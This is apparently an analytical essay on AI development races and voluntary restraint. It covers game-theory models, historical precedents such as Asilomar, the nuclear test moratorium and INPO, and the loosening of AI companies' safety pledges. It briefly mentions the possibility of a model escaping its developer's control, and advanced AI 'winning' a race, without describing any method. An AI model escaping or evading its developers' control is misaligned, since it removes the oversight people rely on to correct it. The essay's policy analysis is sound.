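Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate slower than the companies' top speed. If the more advanced company goes above the threshold, it risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

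When the risk is low, permanent pacing cannot hold, because either company gains by racing ahead. When the risk is high, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. In between, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing, and that loss is enough to keep it racing.

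The threat of a future race can keep companies pacing, much as in the repeated game above, but the threat is weaker when progress is hidden. Suppose companies see one another's models only on release, six months after building them, and that safety advances at half the companies' top speed. A company that secretly races for those six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. Its rival can then race too, but no faster, so the lead lasts. Pacing breaks down once the delay in seeing rivals' models exceeds some critical length, unless the risk is so high that companies would pace anyway. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay.

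Transparency can also tempt companies to keep racing until a rival stops. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each company suspects that its rival may be irrational and never stop. Fast detection encourages a company to stop first, since a rational rival will soon notice and follow. But it also means a company loses less by racing until it sees that its rival has stopped. In one numerical example, each company puts the chance that its rival is rational at only about 8%, and the assumed risk of disaster is very high. There, a moderate increase in detection speed makes an agreement to stop together unstable, and detection must become much faster before it is worthwhile to stop first. If trust is too low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

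These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' because competitors can respond to information differently in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that learns it has a close rival can only take more risk, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, a company that sees its rival slow down can slow down too. Information about rivals is therefore more likely to help when companies already have some understanding that if one slows down, the others will too.

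*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition might speed up AI development. In its model, three companies compete during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gains the full benefit of arriving earlier, including a better chance at a commercial prize, but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. In the main scenario, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much risk as would justify the delay for the three companies together.

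If the companies race, they get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If only one company slowed to the rule's pace, its rivals would slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That drop is about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve.

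Gan's figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half their compute on research, then adjusted the strength of competition for the prize to produce that result. If racing instead carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers that chance to about 4%. If racing carries less than about a 12% chance, no strength of competition produces the assumed race.

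In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. Withholding methods therefore helps keep the race going. But the result requires complete and immediate publication, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who would receive the same findings.

### Is there only one winner?

Many of these models assume that the first company gains much more than the second. Askell and colleagues themselves question this assumption. Later entrants can build on the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer, and in some industries these advantages outweigh those of being first. AI development may also have no end point, in which case companies would compete to stay ahead indefinitely, as they do in many industries. The small gap between the best closed and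 open-weight models in 2026 fits continuing competition better than a contest with one permanent winner.

If the objection is right, restraint is easier to sustain. A company that loses little by coming second risks less by slowing down alone, and if the race has no end, rivals have time to punish a company that breaks an agreement to slow down.

However, a race doesn't have to be winner-take-all. In Gan's main scenario, a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has only a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. This moderate reward for being ahead is enough to produce the 18-month race. If the prize depends half as much on arriving early, the race lengthens to about 29 months, still far short of 69.

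Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that perpetual races tend to produce one entrenched leader, and recursive self-improvement might speed that up. If each company believes that the first to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead, all of them may race even if the belief is false.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out and reject the prisoner's dilemma. They argue that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. A state that speeds up to gain a lead may therefore fail to gain it because its rivals speed up too.

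Katja Grace made a related argument in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (Time, 2023). She wrote that one side can win a classic arms race, but in this one "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks Bob might sprint anyway and would be less careful.

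Grace concedes that researchers and investors may gain from racing even when society doesn't, and she thinks that calling AI an arms race encourages them. In her analogy of a crowd on thin ice, people may also disagree about how thin the ice is. Someone who thinks it will hold has good reason to sprint, and one sprinter is enough to endanger the whole crowd.

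## Voluntary restraint in weapons, biology and industry

Scientists, governments and companies promised to hold back from dangerous work decades before AI companies considered doing so. The game models suggest that such promises last when a party gains little by breaking them, when others soon notice a breach, and when a penalty follows. But the models use invented payoffs, so real cases are a useful check on them. The relevant facts in each case are how many parties made the promise, what one of them could gain by breaking it, who would have noticed, what authority backed it, how long it lasted, and why it ended or held.

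### Biologists pause their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into recombinant DNA. They copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger, and the biochemist Paul Berg formed a committee.

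In July 1974 an eleven-member committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter asking scientists everywhere to join its members in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. For a third type, which joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, the members asked only for caution. They conceded that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen.

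The committee set no end date, but it asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early the next year.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. But a secret breach would have been of little use, because the main thing a biologist could gain from a banned experiment was a publication, which would have exposed the breach. Few laboratories had the necessary skills anyway, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed much of the technique, were on the committee.

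Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal by Berg's committee to the nuclear physicists' secrecy of 1939. The physicists had asked colleagues to hide results, whereas the committee asked scientists not to produce certain results.

In February 1975 well over a hundred scientists and some lawyers met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to replace the pause, which had lasted about seven months, with rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The rules covered physical containment, such as sealed cabinets, and biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They became the model for the NIH's 1976 guidelines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. The NIH could withdraw funding from an institution that broke the guidelines.

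Competition soon strained the new rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing other laboratories to copy the gene for rat insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the copies and repeated the work with an approved version.

The AI pause letter of 2023 also relied on voluntary cooperation, but the 1974 committee had several advantages. Its members promised to stop their own experiments, while most signers of the 2023 letter did not run frontier companies. The committee also named specific experiments and a meeting at which to reconsider. The commercial stakes were small, although Stanford applied for a patent on the technique during the pause. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a stronger model without publishing how it works, and can use the model in its own research without disclosing that it exists.

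### The nuclear test moratorium

During the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested many of their nuclear weapons in the open air, and the public feared the fallout. On March 31, 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the other two did. According to the National Security Archive, this put Washington under great political pressure. McDonnell (2023) recounts in *Working with the Adversary* that the moratorium became firm only after seven months and many hurried tests. It then held for nearly three years without a treaty.

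A party that broke the moratorium could try out new weapon designs and intimidate its rivals. Other states would quickly detect a large explosion in the atmosphere, but a small one underground could pass for an earthquake. The Americans and British therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union feared that the inspectors would spy and might expose its vastly exaggerated claims about how many nuclear weapons it could deliver, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

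It was also unclear what counted as a test. During the moratorium, American weapons scientists secretly ran experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. President Eisenhower had approved them on the grounds that they were not weapon tests.

Support for the moratorium was weakening well before it ended. Eisenhower declared in December 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* describes nuclear-weapons establishments pushing hard for new tests, and tension peaking in August 1961 when the Berlin Wall went up. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1 and within two months had exploded dozens of bombs, one with a force of about 50 megatons.

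The Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing two days before it did so, so better detection would not have saved the moratorium. The main penalty was that the United States would resume too, which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was willing to accept. He also had a head start, because the moratorium covered explosions but not preparations, and he had told his scientists in July to get ready. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

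The attempt did some good. The new tests renewed public fear of fallout, and according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, this pressure forced the governments to negotiate. In 1963 the three powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which they could not agree how to check.

McDonnell compares the moratorium with two other early attempts at nuclear cooperation, one successful and one not. He concludes that cooperation is more likely to last when neither side expects to fall behind because of it, when leaders think far ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. He also advises inspecting closely enough to catch cheating in time, but not so closely that inspection becomes a way to gather intelligence.

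AI companies face several of the same difficulties. Like France, a developer outside an agreement can keep going and give those inside it a reason to leave. A company that pauses training can keep buying chips, collecting data and designing its next model, then resume with a head start. It can also argue over definitions, for instance by calling a large training run an experiment. Training a model is harder to detect than a large nuclear test was, because it releases no fallout that a rival can collect from the air.

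### Matching cuts in 1991

Tactical nuclear weapons are short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield, such as nuclear artillery shells. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons abroad and at sea and destroy many of them. He challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps, and President Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching cuts eight days later. Bush and Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further measures in January 1992.

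The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest numerical cut the country had ever made so quickly, according to Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*. The initiatives may not account for the whole drop, because that figure covers all nuclear weapons. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, presents them as an alternative to conventional arms control. The two governments did not have to negotiate a text or get a legislature to ratify it, and a small team on each side worked out its government's position.

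Washington and Moscow could move quickly because both already wanted much of what they were promising. Sokov and Potter explain in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow worried above all about keeping control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus as the Soviet Union broke up. Washington had similar reasons for its promises. A government that fears losing a weapon to rebels gains by withdrawing it, whether or not its rival does the same, so this was not a prisoner's dilemma.

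No inspectors checked whether the promises were kept, and the cuts lasted best for the weapons that were least wanted. Neither side gave up everything it might have. The United States kept some warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage and did not decide to retire them until 2010. The US State Department maintains that Russia has not fully kept its promises, and Russia still has a large tactical arsenal.

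Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model resembles Bush's first step, because the company acted alone and its rivals may do the same. But Bush gave up weapons that had lost much of their military purpose, whereas frontier models are Anthropic's main source of income. AI companies could probably match one another's restraint more easily on practices that none of them values much, such as training models on detailed instructions for making pathogens.

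### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He asked for nothing in return. Military planners doubted that the weapons were reliable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had an interest in discouraging a cheap weapon that poorer states could use against it.

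The Biological Weapons Convention dates from 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and more than 180 states have joined. But it does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia has one today.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then violated it. From the early 1970s it expanded its weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it, and some leading Western scientists found the Soviet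 explanation plausible.

Outsiders learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, more than fourteen years after the convention came into force. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992, the year Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed.

Alibek said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States still had a secret programme. If that belief was sincere, the lack of inspections hurt the convention both by letting the Soviet Union cheat without being caught and by leaving the United States unable to prove that it was complying. In the assurance game, a party that cannot see its rival holding back may race even if it would prefer that neither side raced.

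Nixon's decision fared better than the convention. The United States gave up an arsenal it hardly needed and did not rebuild it, despite massive Soviet cheating.

As in biology, much AI work looks the same from outside whether it is harmless or dangerous. A data centre may be answering customers' questions or training a much stronger model. But unlike the Soviet Union with its anthrax, companies usually want to sell what they build, and their products reveal something about their progress. The convention is therefore a better guide to models that a company keeps for its own research than to those it sells. Its history also supports legal protection for whistleblowers, since insiders may be the first to reveal that a company is cheating.

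### Chemical companies grade themselves

The chemical industry created Responsible Care, its voluntary safety programme, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Canadian companies launched it in 1985, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1989. The association needed to improve the industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

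Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their pollution but did not set an amount. Each company assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled anyone by the time King and Lenox studied it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

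King and Lenox compared the programme's members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using emissions data that factories had to report to the federal government. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

A pound of one chemical can be far more harmful than a pound of another, so they weighted each by its toxicity. The weight was 1 divided by the number of pounds whose accidental release required emergency action. For the most toxic chemicals that threshold was one pound, and for isopropyl alcohol it was 5,000, so a pound of the former counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry that year:

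relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

A positive figure meant that a facility was dirtier than its peers. To get a figure for a whole company, they averaged its facilities' figures, giving larger facilities more weight. They could then test whether members improved faster than non-members.

Companies were more likely to belong to the programme if they were large, well known or dirtier than their peers. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but this test could only detect a change in companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that membership slowed it.

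King and Lenox suggest that some companies used their membership of the programme to deflect criticism, since outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was making an effort. In *Policing Pollution*, Gunningham (1994) had already identified collective action problems in the programme.

Responsible Care may still have done some good. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the period. Non-members began improving faster after 1989, possibly because the programme drew critics' attention to them. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier, or improved in ways that emissions data do not capture. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). By then the industry had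 replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a similar weakness. Its signatories did not say how much risk their controls and audits should remove, so a company could do everything it promised and still race its competitors. The accord does call for outside evaluators, which Responsible Care lacked in its first decade.

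### Nuclear operators inspect one another

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They feared that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. INPO has no legal authority over the companies, as GAO, Congress's auditor, noted in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, has that authority and can fine a company or shut down a plant.

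The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how it worked around 2010. About 20 people inspected each plant every two years. Some were INPO staff and others were experts on loan from the industry, who could not come from the company under inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and writing up their findings. INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

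Once a year, INPO's president revealed every plant's grade to all 26 chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no plant had received that grade since the late 1980s.

The companies' mutual insurer also charged higher premiums for plants with worse grades, and it required every company either to belong to INPO or to show equivalent oversight. No company had ever left INPO. In practice, according to the oil spill commission, the insurer's board would soon have discussed cancelling the cover of any company that did.

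INPO showed its influence at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner did not respond adequately, and INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan to reopen, and several top executives lost their jobs.

The NRC and INPO try to keep their roles separate. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO instead of carrying out its own inspections. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not take copies or use them as a basis for regulation. INPO kept the reports confidential because it thought people would be less candid if the public could read them. This secrecy may have kept the public from learning of some safety problems. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC did not publish a safety notice because INPO had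 already warned the industry privately.

The nuclear industry has greatly reduced emergency shutdowns since 1979. King and Lenox cite a study by Joseph Rees that credits INPO with making accidents less likely. It is hard to know how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every company with a nuclear plant belonged to it, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

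The two industry programmes differ in more than enforcement. Far fewer companies run nuclear plants than make chemicals, and regulation limited competition between nuclear operators when INPO began. Safety measures also often recovered their cost, because a plant that avoids emergency shutdowns sells more electricity. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finding that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

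INPO therefore shows how competitors can make one another safer, but it offers little evidence on whether they can slow one another down, because its members never had to agree to produce less electricity. An AI company that agrees to slow down may have to give up sales or a technical lead. The oil spill commission also warned that companies with valuable trade secrets may not want a rival's experts inspecting their work, and this obstacle applies to AI too.

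Voluntary bodies can have difficulty recruiting new competitors, as INPO recently has. Of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, according to Camacho. One of the nine said it was too early to commit. TerraPower, a larger developer, joined as an operating member in July (Marlin, 2026, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*).

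Meanwhile the NRC was planning fewer inspections, partly because its chair considered the industry's safety culture strong. He called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But INPO's influence has depended partly on the NRC's ability to act when a company ignores INPO. A voluntary scheme may therefore stop working if the government relaxes its oversight in response to the scheme's success.

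### Comparing the cases

| Case | Parties | Gain from a breach | Visibility of a breach | Authority behind the promise | Duration and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Biologists worldwide, few with the skills | Being first to publish | High once published | Other scientists, then the NIH as funder | About seven months; no known breach, then guidelines |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Three states | Better weapons and intimidation | High for large tests, low for small underground ones | None | Nearly three years; the Soviet Union openly resumed |
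| Tactical nuclear cuts, 1991 | Two states | Small for most of the weapons | Partial, without inspections | None | Large cuts within a few years; Russia's compliance is in dispute |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Now more than 180 states | A secret arsenal | Very low | A treaty without inspectors | Still in force; the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Responsible Care in the US, 1989 | 130 to 160 companies in the study | Lower costs with the same good name | Low under self-assessment | A trade association that expelled nobody | Continues with stronger checks; members improved no faster at first |
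| INPO, 1979 | Every US company with a nuclear plant | Lower spending on safety | High to inspectors and peers, low to the public | The NRC and an insurer | More than 46 years; no company had left by about 2010 |

Parties kept their promises best where they had little to gain from breaking them, as with the biologists and the two presidents, or where somebody could punish a breach, as with INPO. Visibility helped, but it was not enough to save the test moratorium, and neither was having only three parties.

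Other evidence on industry programmes supports this conclusion. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes use outside pressure to discipline members, often have third parties check compliance, and give members a forum for changing the rules. The oil spill commission described two voluntary programmes that failed. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks, but its chairman abandoned the programme as "fundamentally flawed" during the 2008 financial crisis. Electricity companies managed toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan until a dam in Tennessee collapsed in 2008 and released more than a billion gallons of it.

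Researchers who apply this record to AI differ in emphasis. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw on aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry-led schemes can be useful for safety. RAND examined seven American compliance systems as possible models for AI security and noted that competitive pressure raises doubts about self-regulation. Both could be right if the schemes work for inexpensive measures but fail when a measure would make a company lose its lead.

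However, a handful of cases cannot establish a rule. They differ in so many ways that several explanations fit them equally well. INPO may have lasted because of the regulator, the insurer, the limited competition or the memory of Three Mile Island. Historians also tend to study famous promises, and many minor ones may have failed unnoticed. McDonnell's conclusions are not independent support, because they come from only three cases, one of which is the test moratorium. Only King and Lenox had a comparison group.

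It is also hard to tell whether a promise changed anything. Parties are most willing to promise restraint when they would give up little, and such promises are the easiest to keep. Bush and Gorbachev might have withdrawn many of their weapons without exchanging announcements. A promise can also look successful because nobody has discovered a breach. In 1978, before the accident at Sverdlovsk, an observer could easily have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success.

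## Safety pledges made by single AI companies

A company that makes a safety pledge on its own can act on it at once, without negotiating with anyone, but it can also rewrite the pledge whenever it likes. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all loosened promises since 2018, and each cited competition as a reason.

### The parts of a pledge

In most pledges about dangerous models, the company names a level of capability it considers dangerous, describes how it will test for that level, promises a response, and explains what it will do if rivals take fewer precautions.

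Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. One threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic tests new models for this ability, and if a model may have it, the company must apply protections called ASL-3. These include stronger security against theft and programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Under the original policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put the protections in place in time.

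The pledge affected Anthropic's behaviour at least once. In May 2025 the company applied the ASL-3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. But eight days earlier it had narrowed the security standard so that the protections no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision, though it made the standard easier to meet.

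Testing is the weakest part of the scheme. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, it had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. A tester who skips these may conclude that a dangerous model is safe. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had created more than minimal risk.

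Better tests would not remove the need for judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached another of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A company has a strong reason to decide that a model hasn't crossed a threshold if it has promised expensive safeguards, or even a pause, once one does. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic later gave this perverse incentive as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy.

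### Two promises from 2018

OpenAI promised in its charter of April 2018 that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The company said it feared that the late stages of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

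In theory this reduces racing, because a leader that expects help from its closest rival has less reason to cut corners. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to qualify. A company that thinks its own approach is the safest will rarely find a rival that qualifies, and OpenAI still competes with both Google and Anthropic.

In June 2018, after the staff protest over Project Maven, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

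Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, justified the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership and said that "democracies should lead in AI development". They said companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together to support national security. The original list had no clause about rivals, but Google still gave up the pledge because of them.

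### Promises made to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, accepted the same eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters), and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later. None of them promised to slow AI development. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered much the same issues.

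In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and graded the sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

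A company that scored zero may still have protected its models, because Wang and colleagues could give credit only for what a company had made public, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. But if outsiders can't tell whether a company keeps its promise, neither can its competitors, so the promise gives them no reason to hold back.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East went further. They agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish their plans before the next summit, in February 2025. If they could not keep the risks below those thresholds, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company would choose its own thresholds and judge its own models. By early 2026 Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with safety frameworks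 like Anthropic's, fewer than had signed in Seoul.

### What if rivals don't follow?

A company that keeps a burdensome promise while its rivals do nothing gets the worst payoff in both games between companies A and B. Companies have tried to protect themselves by including clauses about rivals in their pledges, and these clauses have become broader over time.

| Text | What the company would do about rivals |
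|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, April 2018 | Help a careful rival that was close to AGI |
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Possibly loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as reckless development by a clearly bad actor |
| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 | Possibly lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Possibly adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
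| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Keep modest safeguards whatever rivals do, and adopt stronger ones if they do too or if it has a clear lead |

OpenAI justified its 2025 clause by arguing that a rival's unprotected model would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. The company would make an adjustment only after confirming that the risks had changed. It would then announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

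This reasoning fits misuse better than loss of control. If a terrorist can already get help from an unprotected model, blocking the same request on a second model may do little good. But a second model that might escape its developer's control adds a separate danger, however badly the first developer behaves. If every company has such a clause, one careless developer can give all the others permission to relax.

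Anthropic made the largest change on February 24, 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its policy, which no longer implied that the company would pause if it could not keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused and others did not, the least careful companies would decide how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In a statement that Firstpost reported, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

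One of the recommendations is security strong enough to keep hostile states from stealing a model. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to reach that level by itself. The company acknowledged that no developer had yet been forced to choose between pausing alone and falling behind, but it gave up the pledge because it thought such a situation likely enough to prepare for.

In exchange, Anthropic promised more openness. Every three to six months it would publish a Risk Report explaining why it considered its models safe enough to use, including some used only internally. It would also publish safety goals and grade its own progress on them, though it called these goals "not hard commitments". It would try to match a competitor's more effective protections if it could do so at a similar cost. It kept the ASL-3 protections. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it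 thought this appropriate, and by July it had revised the policy four more times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Williams and Freund first disliked the revision but came to see it more positively. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the clause about rivals, but that would have given it an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge and openly explain why, which they consider the best option. They also doubt that Anthropic would have paused under the pledge.

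They also describe what the company gave up. A promise to pause made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate protection, and an actual pause would have been a convincing signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A report saying that the risk is too high but the company will continue anyway would not get the same reaction. Critics were angrier. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some decided that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

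The change in Anthropic's starting point may matter more than the wording. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals fell short, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs. In an assurance game, both arrangements can end with everyone being careful. But if all the companies begin with weak safeguards and wait for another to raise its own first, the safeguards can stay weak even though each company would prefer a safer industry.

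Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mainly on public documents and reporting, plus a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

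The grades depend on what the reviewers consider important, and the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk. Mistral, a French company, objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls. The finding about pause commitments is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts. All four companies had also promised in Seoul that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. No government penalised them for weakening their policies.

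### The race to the top

Dario Amodei thinks one company's good behaviour can spread to others without any agreement, a process he calls the "Race to the Top". His main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

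Anthropic's scaling policy is the best evidence that practices spread. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund report that these served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Competition for staff and customers was not the only reason the frameworks spread, because governments had asked for them in Seoul. But officials could ask for them partly because Anthropic and a few others had shown what one looked like.

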